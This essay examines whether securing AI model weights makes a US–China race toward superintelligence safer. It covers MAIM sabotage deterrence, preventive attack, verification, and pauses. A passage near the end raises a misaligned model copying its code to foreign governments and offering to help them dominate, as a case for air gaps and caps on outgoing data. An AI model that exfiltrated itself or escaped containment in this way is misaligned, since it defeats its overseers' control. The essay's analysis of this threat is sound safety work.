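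Even willing governments would have to check on each other. Large data centres are hard to hide, which makes checking easier, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that more efficient methods could make powerful AI harder to monitor. Inspections could also reveal sensitive information. Giving outside evaluators the same access as lab employees would create a similar risk, because foreign intelligence services would have more people they could try to recruit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that an AGI agreement would need very strong penalties, possibly even for small violations. They found few concrete proposals for enforcing one, but they point out that the Cold War rivals managed substantial cooperation.

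Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposes American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the building of its successors. He still wants coordination with China alongside export controls. He also welcomes the two governments' agreement to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline is much easier to agree on than a limit on progress.

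### Threaten sabotage

A country that can neither protect its models nor reach an agreement might still be able to stop its rival from racing. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutually assured destruction. Each state refrains from making a bid for superintelligence because it expects its rivals to disable the project. The rivals would start with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks if necessary, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

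According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the three consider such threats cheaper and less likely to fail than a massive investment in racing. MAIM also requires less trust than an agreement. In the game, it makes racing alone much less attractive, because the racer must expect an attack on its project before it can win.

Barnett and Scher write that for MAIM to work, labs would have to keep out thieves who do not work for a state, so that dangerous models did not spread, but states would still have to be able to see and sabotage each other's projects. The labs' present weak security would then help to keep the peace between states. These requirements suggest a level between SL3 and SL5 on RAND's scale, although the scale rates protection against theft, not sabotage.

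However, a rival state that could get deep enough into a lab to ruin its model might often be able to copy the model instead. A rival that feared superintelligence itself would have reason to sabotage the project, but one that only feared falling behind might prefer to steal the model and let the leader keep paying for the research. MAIM would not deter that kind of race, because the rival would want the leader to continue.

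The main objection to MAIM is that it could start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the security of large AI projects to improve, perhaps because many AIs will be finding and fixing flaws. They add that even in wartime, few cyberattacks have done severe damage to a chosen target. If sabotage and hacking stopped working, only the threat of missiles would remain. A government might then strike a data centre because it wrongly believed its rival was training a superintelligence there, and the rival might have nuclear weapons.

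Deterrence also works only if all the states involved believe in it. A government that doubts that AGI would be decisive, or doubts that its rival thinks so, may cross its rival's red line without knowing it exists. The arrangement would not last either, because better chips and methods would eventually let states train dangerous models without large data centres that others could watch and attack.

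MAIM might still provide time for safety research and negotiation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether states should pursue it, because both MAIM and a race could lead to nuclear war and they cannot tell which is more dangerous. Barnett and Scher, who favour an internationally enforced halt, think the danger of war is high under both a standoff based on sabotage and an American national project. They consider loss of control less likely under the standoff, because AI would develop more slowly. But they worry most that the standoff would be stable only while states could see into each other's projects and sabotage them, and a lab that secured its weights against theft would probably make both harder.

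## If the weights can be secured, does racing become safer?

If American labs could reliably keep their weights from China, the United States could reach AGI first and stay ahead until China caught up through its own work, as the case for racing requires. But China would also lose its easiest way of catching up, and Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that it might then turn to force.

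### Steal the model or stop the project

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the advocates' assumptions that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The advantage would be decisive only if AI improved very fast, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress, and only if the technology could undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. They argue that anyone who believes all this should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

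If China cannot spy on an American project, it loses a possible way to keep pace and has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. China might limit itself to cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, betting that the United States would not risk nuclear war in reply. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about advanced AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is modest evidence, because players in a game lose nothing by attacking.

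They consider three conditions under which a race might avoid a serious risk of war, and reject each:

1. China has not noticed what superintelligence would mean. But then it is not racing, and the United States has no rival to beat.
2. The United States can mislead China about how far it has got. They doubt this, because the project's buildings, electricity use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away.
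3. China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning to leave the project alone. The race would then be dangerously close, with no time to spare for safety.

They dismiss the first condition too quickly. A country might race because it expects its rival to start taking AGI seriously only later, and wants to finish before then. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to hurry even though he doubted that China's leaders were taking AGI seriously yet. The weakness of this plan is that an American crash programme might convince them to take it seriously sooner.

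### Is there anything in between?

The dilemma treats theft as either possible or impossible, whereas real security makes it more or less likely. Suppose domination would cost the rival 100 points, and an attack would cost it *c* points, including retaliation. If the leader keeps its weights, it achieves dominance with probability *p*. The rival steals them in time to prevent this with probability *q*, and an attack would stop the project with probability *w*. The rival does better by attacking than by waiting if

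100 × *p* × (1 − *q*) × *w* > *c*.

| What the rival believes | *p* | *w* | *c* | It attacks if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance is likely and an attack would work | 90% | 90% | 40 | 51% |
| An attack might well fail | 90% | 50% | 40 | 11% |
| Dominance is doubtful | 40% | 90% | 40 | Never |
| Retaliation would be almost as bad as domination | 90% | 90% | 80 | 1% |
| Covert sabotage is cheap but unreliable | 90% | 30% | 5 | 81% |

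The numbers are only illustrative. The top row is closest to what Katzke and Futerman assume, and even there a middle ground exists. A rival with a 60% chance of stealing the model would rather wait than fight, which leaves the leader a 40% chance of keeping its weights without a war. Few governments would stake a national project on those odds. Where war would badly hurt the rival or is unlikely to work, the leader could make its weights much safer without provoking one. But sabotage that carries little penalty for the rival is tempting at almost any level of security, and a rival can also try espionage first and sabotage later.

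There are good reasons to doubt the top row. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI won't overturn nuclear deterrence. Nobody could test a disarming strike or a perfect missile defence under real conditions, and the defender could respond with decoys, isolated networks and other ways of delivering its weapons. Karl Mueller of RAND cautions in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly feared a disarming strike might still attack.

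In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that an attack would work, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, so no single moment would justify a strike. A sudden intelligence explosion would prove him wrong about the small steps, but the targets would be no easier to hit.

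A race might also be safe if the lead were too small to frighten rivals. The lead would have to be long enough for the leader's safety work but too short for conquest. If Aschenbrenner is right that safety takes longer than conquest, a rival that expected the leader to skip the safety work would see any lead long enough for safety as long enough for conquest. To reassure that rival, the leader would have to prove that it was spending the time on safety. If superintelligence takes many years to change the military balance, a much wider range of leads would allow safety work but not conquest, but coming first would also be worth less.

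### Who would attack whom?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers in a race: losing the race, causing a war, and losing control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a country falling behind would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Even if they don't, it is hard to imagine them fighting a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they might not be able to destroy a rival's AI programme.

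However, governments have risked nuclear war before to avoid a shift in power, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry about a war that starts for another reason. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so a race would add to the danger of a crisis there. A race would also speed up the automation of warfare, giving leaders less time to think.

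The leading country could be the one that attacks. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. Both versions rely on reasoning about scenarios because no state has yet faced this choice.

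According to the revised paper, as quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the danger is greatest if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a durable benefit from being first. Weight security would help make that benefit durable. The United States would have little monopoly left to defend by the time it considered a strike if China could steal the model within weeks, but if China needed another year of its own research, American leaders could be tempted to strike during that year. Katzke and Futerman's dilemma leaves out the danger of an American strike, which could persuade China to strike first.

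### Power at home

A model that could defeat foreign armies would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. Katzke and Futerman think the controller might be one company, one project leader or part of the national security establishment, and that a coup would be far more likely to succeed with it. Aschenbrenner fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent, and Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly on it could produce a dictator in America.

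Strict security could make this worse, because fewer people would be in a position to notice misuse of the model or object to it. But some of the same rules protect against a usurper. For example, the two-person rule in the draft SL5 standard would hinder a lone executive who wanted to use the model secretly, though not leaders who chose both approvers. Leaving the weights easy to steal would be a poor remedy, because it would break the American monopoly by giving the same power to the Chinese government.

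### Does better security encourage racing?

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the consensus that labs should improve their security. It argues that if anyone could steal any model, nobody would profit from training one, and only philanthropists would pay for AGI. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate all the others, so everyone would have a strong incentive to invest and race. Each improvement in security should therefore make racing more attractive. Another forum writer adds that better security makes losing the race worse, because the loser can no longer steal the winner's model.

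Both effects follow from the payoffs used earlier for a dangerous race. If either country could steal a lone racer's model with probability *q*, a country would gain 1 − 3*q* points by racing when its rival held back and 1 − *q* points by racing when its rival also raced. Both gains rise as *q* falls.

The post also points out a problem with the argument, which implies that nobody would invest heavily in AGI while states can steal the result. Yet OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round, explicitly to build AGI. One likely explanation is that investors worry mostly about commercial competitors. A lab can earn a lot from a model before a foreign state copies it, and the copy may never compete for the same customers. If so, protection against Chinese spies would do little to speed up companies.

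Governments might respond more strongly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes AGI exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would bypass the US government's usual procedures. This fits the forum argument, but people who believe in a first-mover advantage may also be more hawkish for other reasons. An exercise could test the effect of security directly by giving two groups of officials the same scenario and telling only one group that the weights were secure.

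Policy documents provide some evidence against the argument. For example, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a race without proposing specific measures to secure the weights. If officials don't currently think theft makes winning less valuable, they won't think better security makes it much more valuable. A confirmed theft of frontier weights would be a stronger test. If the argument is right, governments and investors should then be less willing to pay for frontier training until the labs improve their security. They might instead spend more to regain the lead, which would be evidence against the argument.

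Another reply, from a participant in an online discussion, is that labs will build an automated AI researcher for commercial reasons, however weak their security. China then steals it, the government secures the labs too late, and the United States has to race to stay ahead. On this view, weak security does not prevent a race, and securing the labs earlier would have given the United States a longer lead and let it go more slowly. The argument seems right about a company already on its way to such a model, but it does not address the worry about a government that has not yet decided whether to race.

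### Secrecy against verification

If the two countries agreed to hold back, each would want to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman use work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to explain why arms control is rare. Inspections have to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger its security. An inspector who came to confirm that a lab was not training a superintelligence might also learn how the lab trained its other models.

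According to research by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, the severity of the conflict depends on the technology. Inspection is easiest when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when the economy and armed forces do not depend on it. AI in general fits neither condition well. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would fit both well, because it would need huge, visible data centres and nobody would rely on the system before it existed. States could also keep training clusters away from the computers that run military AI. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection could become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites.

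Vaynman and Volpe themselves are less hopeful than Katzke and Futerman. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are often functionally identical. They would rather have a cartel of leading states and companies make military AI recognisable, for instance by giving it distinct hardware. Katzke and Futerman's optimism is justified only if a bid for superintelligence would look different from the training of the next commercial model. At the moment it might not, since labs already keep training more powerful models for their customers.

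An SL5 site would be easier to recognise than an ordinary data centre, and satellites could still find it, but outsiders would have more trouble learning what happened inside. Katzke and Futerman also count on whistleblowers and outside auditors to report what they have seen, which strict security is meant to prevent. Rendall and colleagues cite the absence of nuclear-style secrecy as a reason to doubt that a race is under way. If American labs adopted that kind of secrecy, China might reasonably conclude that a race had begun.

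Some participants in an online discussion thought that poor security might calm a race, because a country that can steal its rival's models knows how good they are. If two equal countries each see a 30% chance that the other is far ahead, both may speed up out of caution, and each will notice the other doing so. A lab could instead let its rival query its models without handing over the weights, but the rival could not be sure it was using the lab's best model.

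Katzke and Futerman argue that even far from perfect verification could be enough, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, a mutual race 1, and holding back alone 0. If racing alone is worth 2, a country does better to hold back once it is more than 11% sure that the other will. If racing alone is worth 9, it has to be more than 50% sure. As in the earlier game, better weight security makes racing alone worth more, so each country needs stronger proof that the other will hold back. The secrecy that comes with better security also makes that proof harder to get.

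Katzke and Futerman point out that strict security also makes a project easier to attack if it concentrates the project in one place. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of destroying any given site, and the project survives as long as one site does. The attacker would then have an 80% chance of stopping a project with one site, but only a 33% chance of stopping one with five. Yet if each site independently had a 5% risk of theft, having five sites instead of one would raise the total risk from 5% to 23%. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, harden and conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, and to promise not to attack China's, but dispersal would make the weights harder to secure and concealment would make verification harder.

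Some of these conflicts are avoidable. Inspectors could count chips and measure electricity use without seeing the weights or the methods, though they would learn more about a project's size than its purpose. Labs can also publish safety techniques while keeping the rest secret. Rendall and colleagues note that during the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

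### Is security worth having anyway?

A country can want secure weights without favouring racing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should prepare for AGI in ways that neither win the race nor slow it, such as making its AI industry more resilient. There is a similar case for protecting weights, though some parts of it are stronger than others.

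The strongest reason to secure the weights is to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists. Fearon considers the spread of weapons of mass destruction to individuals and small groups a greater threat than war between major powers over AGI. Even Security Level 3 (SL3) would help, although Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI to make such attackers more capable.

None of the objections to secure racing applies to the benefit of keeping model weights from terrorist groups, because doing so gives China no reason to go to war. But this benefit may not last long, since a group that could not steal a dangerous model might soon be able to download an open-weight equivalent. Some participants in the online discussion doubted that a small group could afford enough chips to do much harm with a stolen model. Others replied that the group might need the model only briefly,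 to get instructions for a weapon.

Security could also help to contain a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Rendall and colleagues repeat a suggestion that such a model might send copies of its code to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world. An air gap and a cap on outgoing data would hinder both this and ordinary theft. They would be less useful against a superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues think could persuade people to help it, so containment matters most before a system becomes that capable. Theft is also only part of the danger. *Implications of the AI security gap* argues that sabotage alone could cause a catastrophe.

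A pause or treaty would be easier to enforce with secure weights. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an international body that would monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large-scale training. Such a ban could not remove a powerful model that a thief had already copied. If states had to stop training but could still steal one another's models, a state that complied would also have reason to fear falling behind one that stole. Security would help enforcement only if inspectors could still do their work. Labs that wait until SL5 is finished to plan for inspections may have to rebuild parts of it. Negotiators could use the time before SL5 is finished to agree on what inspectors should see.

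Of the benefits of racing, a lead that leaves time for safety work is the most vulnerable to the objections. One participant in the online discussion imagined a leading company that needed about eight months at full speed to get from an automated AI researcher to superintelligence. If a rival with a fifth of the company's computing power stole the automated researcher, the company might fear losing within five months and would hurry. If the weights were secure, the rival would need at least another year to build its own, so the company could count on 17 months, enough to finish the work at half speed with about a month left.

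Those 17 months help only if the rival leaves the project alone and the leader spends them on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the current US government would spend them that way, since it aims for global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. If it used the whole lead to get further ahead, China would have more reason to attack, and the safety work would not have advanced.
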